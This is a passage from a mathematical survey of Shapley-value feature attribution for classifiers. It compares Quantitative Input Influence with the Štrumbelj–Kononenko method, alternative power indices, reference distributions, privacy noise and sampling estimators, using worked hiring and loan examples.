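$$\iota_Q(i, S) = Q(X_{-S}U_S) - Q(X_{-S \cup \{i\}}U_{S \cup \{i\}}) = \iota_Q(S \cup \{i\}) - \iota_Q(S).$$

This is a marginal contribution in the game $v(S) = \iota_Q(S)$. A coalition here is the set of inputs that the auditor replaces, whereas in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's game it is the set of features that keep their values. Datta and colleagues use the Shapley value to average each input's marginal contributions into one number.

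The table shows the calculation for two young people whom the classifier rejects. Age and income are independent and evenly split. The quantity of interest is the decision each person received, so the first three rows give the probability that the decision changes.

| | Young, low income | Young, high income |
|---|---|---|
| Redrawing age alone | 0 | 1/2 |
| Redrawing income alone | 0 | 0 |
| Redrawing both | 1/4 | 1/4 |
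| Shapley value of age | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Shapley value of income | 1/8 | −1/8 |

For the person with a high income, redrawing income as well as age halves the chance of a different decision, because the new income may be low. Income therefore gets a negative value in the explanation of the rejection, which makes sense because the high income counted in this person's favour.

### Why the Shapley value, without additivity

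Datta and colleagues accept three of Shapley's four axioms for QII: symmetry, dummy and efficiency. Efficiency requires the influences to add up to the effect of redrawing every input at once. Redrawing them all replaces the person with a random member of the population, so the influences on the actual decision add up to the probability that a random person gets a different decision. If 95% of the population gets the same decision as the person, the influences add up to only 0.05. Datta and colleagues find this natural, because changing inputs is unlikely to make a difference when almost everyone gets the same decision.

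Datta, Sen and Zick reject additivity as a reason for choosing the Shapley value because they argue it would imply that multiplying $Q$ by a constant must multiply every influence by the same constant, which they find hard to justify. But their own definitions have this property. Unary QII is a difference between two values of $Q$, so if the auditor reports hiring rates in percentage points instead of fractions, every influence becomes 100 times larger, as it should.

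Additivity also implies that an input's Shapley value for a group's rate is the average of its Shapley values for the group's members, because the influence of any set of inputs on the rate is the average of its influences on the members. The gap between groups has no such simple rule, because it is an absolute difference and changing the inputs can reverse which group has the higher rate.

Datta and colleagues replace the additivity axiom with strong monotonicity, relying on a theorem that H. Peyton Young published in 1985. Strong monotonicity requires that if an input's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one game as in another, its value must be at least as large too. They give the example of someone who receives transparency reports for two loan applications. If gender had a consistently greater effect on the first decision than on the second, the first report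 should give it a greater influence. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only value that satisfies symmetry, efficiency and strong monotonicity.

The interactions from the previous section make it possible to see why. An input's marginal contributions depend only on the interactions that include it. Deleting all the other interactions from the game leaves its marginal contributions unchanged, so by monotonicity its value must stay the same too. In a game with no interactions at all, symmetry and efficiency give everyone zero. The proof then adds interactions one at a time:

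- An input that is missing from at least one interaction has the same value as in a smaller game without that interaction, and the earlier steps have already determined that value.
- Inputs that belong to every interaction are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal values, and efficiency determines what those values are.

No step involves a choice, so only one division can satisfy the axioms. The dummy axiom also follows, because an input that contributes nothing has the same marginal contributions as in the game with no interactions.

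Young's theorem leads to the same Shapley value, which is additive even if additivity is not listed as an axiom. Datta and colleagues have therefore given a new justification for the same numbers. That justification is incomplete, because they cite the theorem for games in general and do not check that it holds for the games QII can generate. Axioms that single out the Shapley value on the class of all games may not do so on a narrower class. Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, notes that Shapley's own axioms do not single it out on the class of strictly monotone games, and shows that Young's axioms do on several well-known classes.

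### The Banzhaf and Deegan–Packel indices

Other ways of combining marginal contributions come from the study of voting power. The Banzhaf index gives every coalition of the other inputs the same weight:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The Banzhaf index weights coalitions as if a fair coin toss decided whether each of the other inputs joined, so medium-sized coalitions get most of the weight. With ten inputs, coalitions of four or five of the other nine get 49% of it. The Shapley value gives every size from zero to nine the same total weight, so coalitions of four or five get 20%.

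Datta and colleagues suggest that the Banzhaf index is more appropriate when large sets of inputs have significant influence, and the Shapley value when small sets may also have significant influence. This advice can fail for very large sets. Suppose that a classifier accepts only applicants who meet ten conditions, one per input, and that an applicant fails all ten. Only redrawing all ten inputs can change the decision, and it does so with some probability $p$. Each input has a Shapley value of $p/10$ but a Banzhaf index of $p/512$. The ten Banzhaf indices add up to about 2% of $p$, so the index is not efficient.

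The Banzhaf index instead satisfies 2-efficiency, so merging two inputs into one gives the merged input the sum of their indices. This could be helpful for data sets that record one fact twice. The adult data set, for example, has one column for a person's level of education and another for the same level as a number. If the auditor merges two of the ten inputs in the example, the Banzhaf index of the merged input is $p/256$, the sum of the two original indices. The total Shapley value of the two inputs, however, falls from $p/5$ to $p/9$ when they are merged. The influence that the Shapley value assigns to education can therefore depend on how many columns the data set uses for it.

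According to *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026), Banzhaf values often rank features much as Shapley values do and have computational advantages for models built from decision trees. *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) argues for using Banzhaf values in feature attribution. However, similar rankings are little help to someone who needs the sizes of the influences to add up.

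The Deegan–Packel index ignores most coalitions. It applies only to simple games, in which every coalition is worth either 0 or 1. A minimal winning coalition is one that is worth 1 but would be worth 0 without any one of its members. Writing $M$ for the set of these coalitions, the index is

$$\delta_i = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{S \in M,\; i \in S} \frac{1}{|S|}.$$

The index treats every minimal winning coalition as equally likely and divides each coalition's worth equally among its members. In an appendix, Datta and colleagues connect the index with Chockler and Halpern's definition of responsibility. They define a variable's responsibility for an outcome as $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other variables one has to change before changing this variable alters the outcome.

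Datta and colleagues illustrate the connection between responsibility and the Deegan–Packel index with an election in which all $2k+1$ voters choose the same candidate. With eleven voters, five others would have to switch before one voter became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. They calculate that the Deegan–Packel index is also $1/(k+1)$, but they overcount the coalitions that contain a given voter. The players' index values always add up to 1, so eleven identical voters must get 1/11 each. Averaging only over the minimal coalitions that include the voter would give 1/6.

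Redrawing inputs at random usually makes the worth of a set a probability strictly between 0 and 1, so the game isn't simple. Biradar and colleagues get a simple game by making a set of inputs worth 1 if some change to its values would alter the decision, and 0 otherwise. Adding inputs to a set then never reduces its worth. Under QII it can, as the table shows for the young person with a high income, where redrawing a second input lowers the worth from 1/2 to 1/4.

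In an example from Biradar and colleagues, a bank approves loans for applicants with a credit score above 700 and a balance above $3,000. It rejects someone with a score of 750 and a balance of $2,500. The balance is the only minimal cause of the rejection, so the Deegan–Packel index assigns all the influence to it. Biradar and colleagues argue that minimal causes make better explanations than averages over all sets. This is convincing if the applicant wants to know what to change. But their game records only whether the decision can change, not how likely it is to change when values are replaced at random, and it cannot show that the good credit score counted in the applicant's favour.

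The explanation depends on the choice of sets as much as on the index. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) applies a version of the Deegan–Packel index to abductive explanations, which are minimal sets of feature values that guarantee the outcome whatever the other values are. For the young person with a low income, either value alone guarantees the rejection, so there are two such sets with one feature each. In the game of Biradar and colleagues, the same rejection has a single minimal cause containing both inputs, because both would have to change to reverse the decision.

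### Four choices behind a transparency report

Datta and colleagues gather the decisions that an auditor has to make into what they call a transparency schema:

| Choice | Usual setting | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity of interest | One person's decision | The gap between two groups |
| Intervention distribution | Values from a random member of the population | The values of one particular person |
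| Difference measure | Subtraction | A distance between probability distributions, for a system whose output is random |
| Aggregation technique | Shapley value | Banzhaf index, or an average over small sets only |

The choices depend on the question the auditor wants to answer. To explain why person A was unsuccessful when person B was successful, the auditor can replace A's inputs with B's instead of random ones. Suppose that A is young with a low income and B is old with a high income. Under the age-and-income classifier, replacing both inputs always changes A's decision and replacing only one never does, so each input gets 1/2. Each got 1/8 with random replacements from the evenly split population. If B is old but has a low income, both inputs get zero, because the classifier rejects B too.

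Datta and colleagues acknowledge that the usual settings also do not account for which changes are possible or desirable. The Shapley value averages over coalitions that include age or race, although the person cannot change either. If only a few inputs can change at once, Datta and colleagues suggest averaging only over small sets.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make a similar case for attribution methods in general. They argue that an attribution has meaning only relative to the assumptions behind it, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions. Their survey covers explanations of single predictions, so it includes no equivalent of QII's quantity of interest, which allows the same definitions to also explain a gap between groups.

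### Protecting the people in the data set

A transparency report draws its replacement values from real people's records, so it could reveal information about those people. Datta and colleagues address this with differential privacy, a guarantee that changing any one record would make little difference to the probability of any published result. The standard method is to add random noise in proportion to the result's sensitivity, which is the most the result can change when one record changes.

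For one person's decision, the sensitivity of the estimated probability after redrawing a set of inputs is at most $1/|D|$, where $|D|$ is the number of records in the data set. In a data set of 30,000 people, the noise can therefore be tiny. For the gap between groups, the sensitivity of the influence is

$$2 \max\left(\frac{1}{|D \cap Y|}, \frac{1}{|D \setminus Y|}\right),$$

which depends on the size of the smaller group. One person among 300 has 100 times as much effect on the group's rate as one among 30,000, so hiding that person takes 100 times as much noise.

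Datta and colleagues consider a result in the adult data set no longer useful if the noise exceeds 0.005. They report that this almost never happens for groups of several thousand people, but happens 8% of the time for the 311 American Indian and Eskimo people and 13% of the time for the 271 people whose race is recorded as "Other". These figures appear too low. With their formula and privacy setting, the noise for the group of 311 is typically about 2/311, or 0.006, and would exceed 0.005 about 46% of the time. The measure is therefore least reliable for small minorities, who may most need an audit for discrimination.

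The noise protects the people who supply the replacement values, but not the person whose decision the report explains. *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* (2024) demonstrates attacks on three leading commercial machine-learning platforms that reconstruct a person's private inputs from the Shapley values in an explanation. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that use explanations, these attacks work even if the person's record was never in the training data. *SoK* also describes a result by Toma and Kikuchi that exact Shapley values for a linear regression can reveal the inputs without error. Since $\varphi_i = \beta_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$, anyone who knows the weight $\beta_i$ and the mean $\mathbb{E}[X_i]$ can solve for $x_i$.

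### The 2015 measure for classified data

A year before QII, Anupam Datta and Zick had published a different measure with Amit Datta and Ariel Procaccia. Datta, Datta and colleagues, in *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*, assume that the analyst has a data set with the classifier's labels but cannot submit new inputs. The measure gives the influence of a feature over the whole data set, not on one person's decision. Let $B$ be the set of people in the data, and write $(a_{-i}, b)$ for person $a$ with the value of feature $i$ changed to $b$. The measure is

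$$\chi_i = \sum_{a \in B} \;\sum_{b:\,(a_{-i},b) \in B} \big|c(a_{-i}, b) - c(a)\big|.$$

For each person, it counts the others in the data set who differ only in feature $i$ and have a different label.

The 2015 paper contains a stronger argument against additivity than the one given for QII. Datta, Datta and colleagues require that renaming a feature's values, for instance swapping "male" and "female", must not change any influence. Together with additivity and the dummy axiom, this forces every influence to be zero. If a classifier accepts exactly one combination of feature values, gender must have the same influence whether that combination belongs to a man or a woman. Adding the two classifiers gives one that accepts both, so gender makes no difference and has zero influence by the dummy axiom. Additivity then requires the two equal influences to sum to zero, so each is zero. Every other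 classifier is a sum of such single-combination classifiers, so gender has no influence in any of them.

This does not apply to the Shapley value in QII, because replacing an input and keeping it are not interchangeable. Datta, Datta and colleagues replaced additivity with a weaker axiom, under which influences add up when one combines separate sets of people with the same label and keeps the people with the other label fixed. They proved that $\chi$ is then the only possible measure, apart from a constant factor.

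If the data set contains every possible combination once, dividing $\chi_i$ by the number of combinations and by the number of values of feature $i$ gives the average probability that the feature is pivotal, with all values equally likely. The 2015 measure is then a special case of average unary QII. If every feature has two values, $\chi$ also coincides with the unnormalised Banzhaf index.

To test the measure on Google's advertising, Datta, Datta and colleagues ran 1,200 simulated browsers with twelve combinations of gender, age and language, and collected 32,451 advertisements. No feature had a strong influence on the advertisements as a whole. For individual advertisements, language had the highest influence, on a Spanish-language advertisement that Google showed only to browsers with Spanish as their language. The researchers describe the results as "illustrative rather than informative".

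The experiment worked because they could create all twelve combinations themselves. Ordinary data sets may contain no two people who differ in just one feature. Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick (2019) found in *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* that the 2015 measure gave zero influence to every feature in a collection of 12,156 photographs of faces, because no two images differed in only one pixel. The zeros in the adult data set had a different cause. There, the auditor could query the classifier for any combination, and changing one input left most people's decisions unchanged.

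QII creates new combinations of feature values when the data lack the comparisons it needs, but some of these combinations may make no sense. Sliwinski and colleagues point out that a classifier of medical records might have to give a result for pregnant men. They propose measures that use only the existing data and compare each case with others even if they differ in several features. However, these measures provide little information about cases with few close neighbours in the data. An auditor with access to the classifier can fill these gaps by querying it, but this again means relying on its outputs for artificial cases.

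## When the two methods give the same numbers

Both methods submit hybrid cases to the classifier. Štrumbelj and Kononenko start with all features masked and reveal some, while Datta and colleagues start with the actual instance and replace some of its inputs. The same set of features can therefore have a different worth in each game, but the Shapley values are equal whenever both games use the same reference distribution.

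The two papers chose different distributions, though. In a small hiring example, that alone changes the contribution of being male from 0.375 to 0.05.

### Revealing features and replacing them

Let $f$ be the score for the label that the analyst wants to explain. For QII on one person's decision, $f$ is 1 if the classifier gives that label and 0 if it doesn't. The worth of revealing the features in $S$ is $v(S)$, as before. Write $w(S)$ for the worth of replacing them:

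$$w(S) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_{N \setminus S}, Z_S)\big].$$

The hybrid in this formula keeps the features outside $S$, so it is the same hybrid that determines $v(N \setminus S)$. Subtracting the base value from both terms gives

$$w(S) = \Big(f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(Z)]\Big) - \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_{N \setminus S}, Z_S)\big] - \mathbb{E}[f(Z)]\Big) = v(N) - v(N \setminus S).$$

The worth of replacing a set is the full change in the prediction minus the part that the remaining features can produce alone. Game theorists call $w$ the dual of $v$. The set of all features has the same worth in both games, so the Shapley values of each game add up to the same total.

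The age-and-income classifier's rejection of the young person with a high income shows how much the games can differ in between. Age and income are again independent and evenly split, so a random person has a 3/4 chance of rejection.

| Features | Worth when revealed, $v$ | Worth when replaced, $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Income | −1/4 | 0 |
| Both | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Revealing the high income lowers the chance of rejection from 3/4 to 1/2, so revealing income has a worth of −1/4. The dual formula then gives 1/4 − (−1/4) = 1/2 as the worth of replacing age and 1/4 − 1/4 = 0 as the worth of replacing income.

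The comparison only works if both methods explain the same label, because with two labels the opposite choice reverses every sign.

### Why the Shapley values agree

When feature $i$ joins a coalition $S$ in the replacement game, its marginal contribution is

$$w(S \cup \{i\}) - w(S) = v(N \setminus S) - v\big(N \setminus (S \cup \{i\})\big).$$

The right-hand side is also a marginal contribution of $i$, but in the revealing game and to the coalition $T = N \setminus (S \cup \{i\})$, which contains every feature that is neither $i$ nor in $S$. If $S$ has $s$ members, $T$ has $n - s - 1$, so both coalitions have the same Shapley weight, $s!\,(n-s-1)!/n!$. As $S$ runs through all the coalitions without $i$, so does $T$, and the two sums therefore contain the same terms with the same weights.

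The proof is more intuitive in terms of the order in which features join. Revealing age and then income produces the same hybrids as replacing income and then age, but in reverse. The Shapley value averages over every order, so it includes each order and its reverse. In the example, age adds 1/4 if the analyst reveals it first and 1/2 if it comes last, and these two values swap in the replacement game. Both games therefore give an average of 3/8 for age and −1/8 for income.

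The effect of replacing feature $i$ alone is $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$. Unary QII is therefore the feature's marginal contribution when the analyst reveals it last, as in the one-feature masking methods of 2008.

The signs of the interactions that Štrumbelj and Kononenko use to define their contributions depend on whether the analyst reveals features or replaces them, as well as on the classifier. For 1 OR 1, the interaction was −1/4 when features were revealed. Replacing either input alone is worth 0 and replacing both is worth 1/4, so the interaction is now +1/4, as it was for AND in the revealing game. Each input still receives 1/8.

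The Banzhaf index also gives the same numbers in both games, because it weights every coalition equally and exchanging $S$ for $T$ cannot matter. The Deegan–Packel index can change. Suppose a bank rejects anyone with a past bankruptcy, and anyone with a low income who also has large debts or a short credit history. An applicant has all four problems. One can look for the minimal sets of facts that guarantee the rejection, or for the minimal sets whose change could reverse it, and these two searches belong to dual games:

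| | Minimal sets | Bankruptcy | Low income | Debts | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that guarantee the rejection | {bankruptcy}, {income, debts}, {income, history} | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Facts whose change could reverse it | {bankruptcy, income}, {bankruptcy, debts, history} | 5/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Bankruptcy and low income tie in the first row, but bankruptcy is clearly ahead in the second. An analyst who uses this index therefore has to say which game it summarises, whereas the choice of game makes no difference to the Shapley value.

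### One hiring decision under four reference distributions

*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) uses a smaller version of the moving company to compare reference distributions. The two binary features are whether an applicant is male and whether the applicant can lift heavy weights, and the classifier hires only men who can lift. The population is 10% women who cannot lift, 40% men who cannot, and 50% men who can, so it has no women who can lift. The instance to explain is a man who can lift, whom the classifier hires with a score of 1.

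Three of the four distributions draw the masked values without regard to the values kept. Merrick and Taly have a convenient tool for these, the single-reference game, in which the masked features take their values from one particular person $r$:

$$v_r(S) = f(x_S, r_{N \setminus S}) - f(r).$$

Averaging $v_r(S)$ over the reference distribution gives $v(S)$. Because the Shapley value is additive, averaging the contributions for $v_r$ in the same way gives the contributions for $v$. One can therefore compute the contributions against each possible person once and reuse them for any reference distribution.

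When the applicant is compared with a woman who cannot lift, being male and being able to lift each contribute 1/2, because he needed both to get the job. Against a man who cannot lift, only his lifting ability makes a difference, so it contributes 1. Against a woman who can lift, being male contributes 1. Against another man who can lift, neither contributes anything, because that man also gets the job. The last three columns of the table give the probability of drawing each person from each distribution.

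| Reference person | Contribution of being male | Contribution of lifting | Uniform | Product of marginals | Joint data distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, cannot lift | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Woman, can lift | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Man, cannot lift | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Man, can lift | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The uniform distribution gives every combination the same probability. The product of marginals keeps the population's shares of men (90%) and of people who can lift (50%), but draws the two features separately. The joint data distribution draws both from the same person. The averages are:

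- Uniform: being male contributes 0.25 × 1/2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.375, and lifting contributes 0.25 × 1/2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.375.
- Product of marginals: being male contributes 0.05 × 1/2 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.075, and lifting contributes 0.05 × 1/2 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.475.
- Joint data distribution: being male contributes 0.10 × 1/2 = 0.05, and lifting contributes 0.10 × 1/2 + 0.40 × 1 = 0.45.

The conditional game needs a separate calculation because the distribution of the masked features depends on which features the analyst keeps. The average score is 0.5 when no features are known. Five in nine men can lift, so learning that the applicant is male raises the average to 5/9, a change of 1/18. Everyone who can lift is a man, so learning that the applicant can lift raises the average to 1, a change of 1/2. Being male adds 1/18 if it comes first and nothing if it comes last, which averages to 1/36, or 0.028.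 Being able to lift adds 1/2 if it comes first and 4/9 if it comes last, which averages to 17/36, or 0.472.

| Reference distribution | Being male | Lifting | Total | Method that Merrick and Taly assign to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 | Štrumbelj–Kononenko |
| Product of marginals | 0.075 | 0.475 | 0.55 | QII |
| Joint data distribution | 0.050 | 0.450 | 0.50 | KernelSHAP, an estimation procedure in the SHAP library |
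| Conditional | 0.028 | 0.472 | 0.50 | SHAP as its inventors first defined it |

The product and joint rows differ only because of the coalition in which both features are masked. If just one feature is masked, its replacement value has the same distribution in either case. With both masked, the average score is 0.45 under the product distribution and 0.5 under the joint distribution, and each feature gets half of the 0.05 difference. Unary QII never masks both features, so it gives 0.1 for being male and 0.5 for lifting under either distribution.

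In this example, the last three rows would be identical if gender and lifting ability were independent. Sarpong and Commey state that, in general, the interventional and conditional games agree only when the features are independent. Even with independent features, the uniform row could differ in other cases, because it doesn't account for how common each value is.

In general, no weighting of reference people can reproduce the conditional game. Merrick and Taly show this with a simpler classifier that hires every man. Lifting ability then contributes nothing in a comparison with any reference person, but the conditional game still gives it 0.05, as much as being male, because people who can lift are more likely to be men. Researchers working on SHAP later argued at length about whether this is a defect.

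### The row that belongs to QII

QII belongs in the joint row, with 0.05 and 0.45, because set QII takes all the new values from the same random person. Datta and colleagues' estimator accordingly draws whole records from the data and keeps only the values of the inputs in the set. Merrick and Taly assign QII to the product row because they understand it to draw each masked feature separately.

The efficiency axiom offers a check on this. Half of this population is not hired, so a random person gets a different decision with probability 0.5, and the influences must add up to 0.5. The joint row adds up to 0.5, but the product row adds up to 0.55.

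The misreading is understandable because Datta and colleagues, in a passage on possible interventions, describe the new values as "drawn independently from the priors of the given input", which sounds like separate draws. For one input, drawing values separately or together makes no difference. For a set of inputs, their formulas make the new values independent of the person's original values, but not of one another.

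Later software is consistent with the joint reading. According to TruEra's *Understanding Quantitative Input Influence (QII)*, the documentation of a commercial version, the influences add up to the prediction minus the average prediction for a set of comparison points. If those points are the moving company's applicants, the total is again 0.5. The documentation also lists additivity as a desirable property, meaning that the influences for a weighted sum of two models should equal the same weighted sum of the two models' influences. Datta, Sen and Zick had rejected additivity in 2016.

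The user can change the comparison points. *A package implements Quantitative Input Influence method*, which documents a Python package for QII, explains how to restrict the pool of replacement values, for example to flowers with sepals longer than 4.6 cm. Two people who use different pools can therefore correctly report different influences for the same classifier and instance, even if they run the same QII software.

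The uniform row fits the 2010 version of the Štrumbelj–Kononenko method, but not necessarily the later one. Merrick and Taly find it somewhat unclear whether the method calls for uniform values or values from the data. In their 2014 paper, Štrumbelj and Kononenko allow other distributions if the features are independent, which gender and lifting ability are not. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) credits that paper with the now common practice of filling in masked features by sampling from the data set. Sampling whole records gives the mover 0.05 and 0.45, the same as under QII. Sampling each feature separately, which enforces independence, gives the values in the product row, 0.075 and 0.475.

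### Contributions as comparisons

Merrick and Taly find it odd that the joint row gives lifting nine times as much as being male. The classifier requires both features and treats them alike, and the applicant has both. They see this as intuitively at odds with the symmetry axiom. The result does not violate the axiom, which applies only to features that add the same amount to every coalition. Here, revealing that the applicant is male adds nothing to the average score, while revealing that he can lift adds 0.4.

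Their solution treats each contribution as an answer to a contrastive question, namely why this person got this score rather than the scores that the reference people got. They take the idea from cognitive psychology, where several researchers argue that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. Nine out of ten applicants are men, so being male distinguishes this applicant from only a tenth of the applicants, while his ability to lift distinguishes him from the half who cannot. Contributions of 0.05 for being male and 0.45 for lifting are therefore a reasonable answer to why he did better than a typical applicant.

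They are much less reasonable as a measure of how strongly the classifier depends on gender. If every applicant in the data were a man, replacing "male" with a value from the data would never change anything. Gender's contribution would be zero, even though the classifier would reject any woman who applied. The uniform distribution avoids this because it includes women no matter how few apply.

Uniform values can be a poor choice on real data. Merrick and Taly trained a model with five features on the adult data set and explained its low prediction for a well-educated person. Like more than 90% of the people in the data, this person had no capital gains. Uniform draws almost always include some capital gain, and the model's average prediction on them was 0.82. Capital gain received a contribution of −0.79, and no other feature's contribution exceeded 0.04 in size. With reference people from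 the data, the average prediction was 0.24. Marital status then had the largest contribution, −0.10, and capital gain had −0.03. Drawing each feature separately from the data (the product of marginals) gave similar values, −0.08 and −0.03. On this model, the choice between uniform values and values from the data mattered far more than the choice between joint and separate draws.

The average over reference cases can also hide differences between the individual comparisons. Merrick and Taly explained a prediction of 210 bicycle rentals for one hour. The time of day contributed only 3 rentals on average, compared with 47 for the temperature, even though it had the largest contribution of all five features in more than 60% of the single-reference games. Its contributions were positive against some hours and negative against others, so they almost cancelled out. For such cases, Merrick and Taly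 suggest grouping the reference cases by how similar their contributions are and giving the average for each group.

A contrastive question also lets the analyst leave out irrelevant comparisons. In another example, a model predicts whether borrowers will default, and an applicant with a high income is rejected with a score of 0.28. Compared with all applicants, the number of recently opened accounts contributed 0.10, and the credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00. Compared only with accepted applicants, recently opened accounts contributed 0.11, and the other three features contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Together, these three features make up about a third of the difference between the applicant and the accepted applicants, but someone who saw only the first explanation would think they played no part in the rejection.

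The transparency schema of Datta and colleagues already allowed such questions because it did not fix the distribution of the replacement values. Replacing person A's inputs with person B's is a single-reference game in the opposite direction. Merrick and Taly's general formula works with any reference distribution, and is therefore the dual of QII for one person's outcome. They still class QII as a method tied to the distribution of the data.

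### From one prediction to a gap between groups

The transparency schema gives the 2010 method when the quantity of interest is one person's score, replacement values are drawn uniformly, differences are taken by subtraction, and the Shapley value combines the results. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's definition does not cover groups, gaps between groups, or indices other than the Shapley value.

The mover example illustrates these other quantities. The table uses the joint data distribution, and each row explains a positive decision, a rate of positive decisions or a gap between two rates. The woman and both kinds of men come from the same population as before.

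| Quantity of interest | Gender | Lifting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision on a man who can lift | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Decision on a man who cannot lift | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Decision on a woman who cannot lift | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| Share of men hired | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.056 |
| Gap between men and women | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.556 |

The company hires five in nine men and no women, so the gap is 5/9, or 0.556. Replacing gender alone reduces the men's rate to 1/2 and leaves the women's at zero, because none of the women can lift. Replacing lifting ability alone has the same effect, because the women's gender is unchanged. Replacing both gives everyone a 1/2 chance and closes the gap. Each input therefore has an influence of 1/18 if replaced first and 1/2 if replaced last, which averages to 5/18, or 0.278.

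Gender accounts for a tenth of the hired man's difference from the average, but for half of the rejected woman's difference and half of the gap between groups. An auditor who read only the explanations of successful applications could easily overlook how much the classifier relies on gender.

The Štrumbelj–Kononenko method can also produce some of these results. The influences on the men's rate are weighted averages of the individual contributions, with weights of 5/9 for men who can lift and 4/9 for men who cannot. Subtracting the women's averages from the men's gives the influences on the gap. This works only because no replacement in this example gives women a higher rate than men.

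Datta and colleagues say their use of game theory is new because it defines a game through random interventions on sets of inputs. Compared with Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 paper, this is new for groups and gaps. But for a single prediction, Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already defined the dual of that game, with uniform values, and divided it with the Shapley value. Both papers cite the same work by Keinan and colleagues, who used the Shapley value to study which parts of biological and artificial neural networks are responsible for their functions. However, none of the 2016 paper's 62 references is by Štrumbelj and Kononenko.

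## Estimating the values by sampling

Computing a Shapley value exactly requires two nested sums. The outer sum runs over coalitions, and the inner one averages the classifier's scores over the possible values of the masked features. With 20 features of five possible values each, there are about a million coalitions, and the empty coalition alone requires 95 trillion scores.

Under QII, the inner average covers the records in the data set instead of every possible combination, but it can still require many scores. For one person's decision, each set of inputs requires one score per record. For a rate across the whole population, each set requires one score for every pair of a person and a record, or about a billion scores for the adult data set.

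Štrumbelj and Kononenko knew of an algorithm by Castro, Gómez and Tejada that estimates Shapley values from a random sample of orders. That algorithm shortens only the outer sum, because the analyst still has to compute the worth of every coalition that comes up. Algorithm 1 in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 paper samples both sums at once.

### One draw of Algorithm 1

Štrumbelj and Kononenko first rewrite a feature's contribution as a single average over all pairs of an order $O$ and a complete instance $y$:

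$$\varphi_i = \frac{1}{n!\,|A|} \sum_{O} \sum_{y \in A} \Big[ f\big(x_{\mathrm{Pre}_i(O) \cup \{i\}},\, y\big) - f\big(x_{\mathrm{Pre}_i(O)},\, y\big) \Big].$$

Each hybrid takes the features in the subscript from $x$ and the others from $y$. Choices of $y$ that differ only in the features taken from $x$ give the same hybrid, so the same hybrid appears several times. But all the hybrids for a given coalition appear equally often, so the repetition doesn't change the average.

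To make one draw for feature $i$, the analyst

1. picks a random order of the features and a random reference instance $y$,
2. builds a hybrid that takes feature $i$ and every feature before it from $x$, and the rest from $y$,
3. builds a second hybrid that differs only in taking feature $i$ from $y$ as well, and
4. subtracts the second hybrid's score from the first's.

The estimate is the average of many such draws.

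The three-feature parity rule gives 1 when an odd number of features equal 1. Suppose we estimate the contribution of feature 2 for the instance $x$ = (1, 1, 1), and we draw the order 3, 2, 1 and the reference instance $y$ = (0, 0, 1). Both hybrids have feature 3 from $x$ and feature 1 from $y$. The first has feature 2 from $x$, so it is (0, 1, 1), with a score of 0. The second has feature 2 from $y$, so it is (0, 0, 1), with a score of 1. This draw therefore gives −1, although the true contribution is 1/6.

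In this example, a single draw is −1 with probability 1/6, 0 with probability 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/3, so it can be far from its expected value of 1/6. In general, the expected value of a draw is exactly $\varphi_i$, because every pair of an order and an instance is equally likely and the contribution is the average over all pairs. The average of $m$ draws is therefore an unbiased estimate for any $m$, and its variance is $\sigma_i^2/m$, where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of a single draw. The procedure also works for continuous features, which the exact 2010 definition does not cover.

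Algorithm 1 starts again for every feature, which wastes predictions. An analyst can instead start from the reference instance and switch the features to their values in $x$ one by one, in the random order. Each switch provides a draw for the feature concerned:

| Step | Instance | Score | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference instance | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | |
| Take feature 3 from $x$ | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 for feature 3 |
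| Take feature 2 from $x$ | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | −1 for feature 2 |
| Take feature 1 from $x$ | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 for feature 1 |

One pass takes $n + 1$ predictions, whereas separate draws for all the features take $2n$. The draws in a pass add up to $f(x) - f(y)$, so the estimates always add up to the prediction minus the average score of the sampled reference instances. Estimates from separate draws add up only approximately. The errors for different features are now related, but each estimate is still unbiased.

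### How many draws are enough

For large $m$, the estimate is approximately normally distributed. To keep its error below $e$ with a given confidence, the analyst needs

$$m_i = \frac{z^2 \sigma_i^2}{e^2}$$

draws, where $z$ is about 2.58 for 99% confidence and 1.96 for 95%. A draw lies between −1 and 1, so its variance is at most 1. For an error of 0.01 at 99% confidence, Štrumbelj and Kononenko put the worst case at approximately 65,000 draws per feature (without rounding, the formula gives 66,300). This number does not depend on how many features there are.

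Actual variances were much lower. In a set of cancer patients' records with 13 features, the variance averaged over the features was at most 0.08 for any classifier tested. The formula then gives about 5,300 draws per feature, or 69,000 for the whole explanation. Across the 23 data sets, the total for the classifier that needs the most draws ranges from about 9,300 to 107,500. The highest total is for a data set with only six features, where the label is 1 if exactly two features have the value 1.

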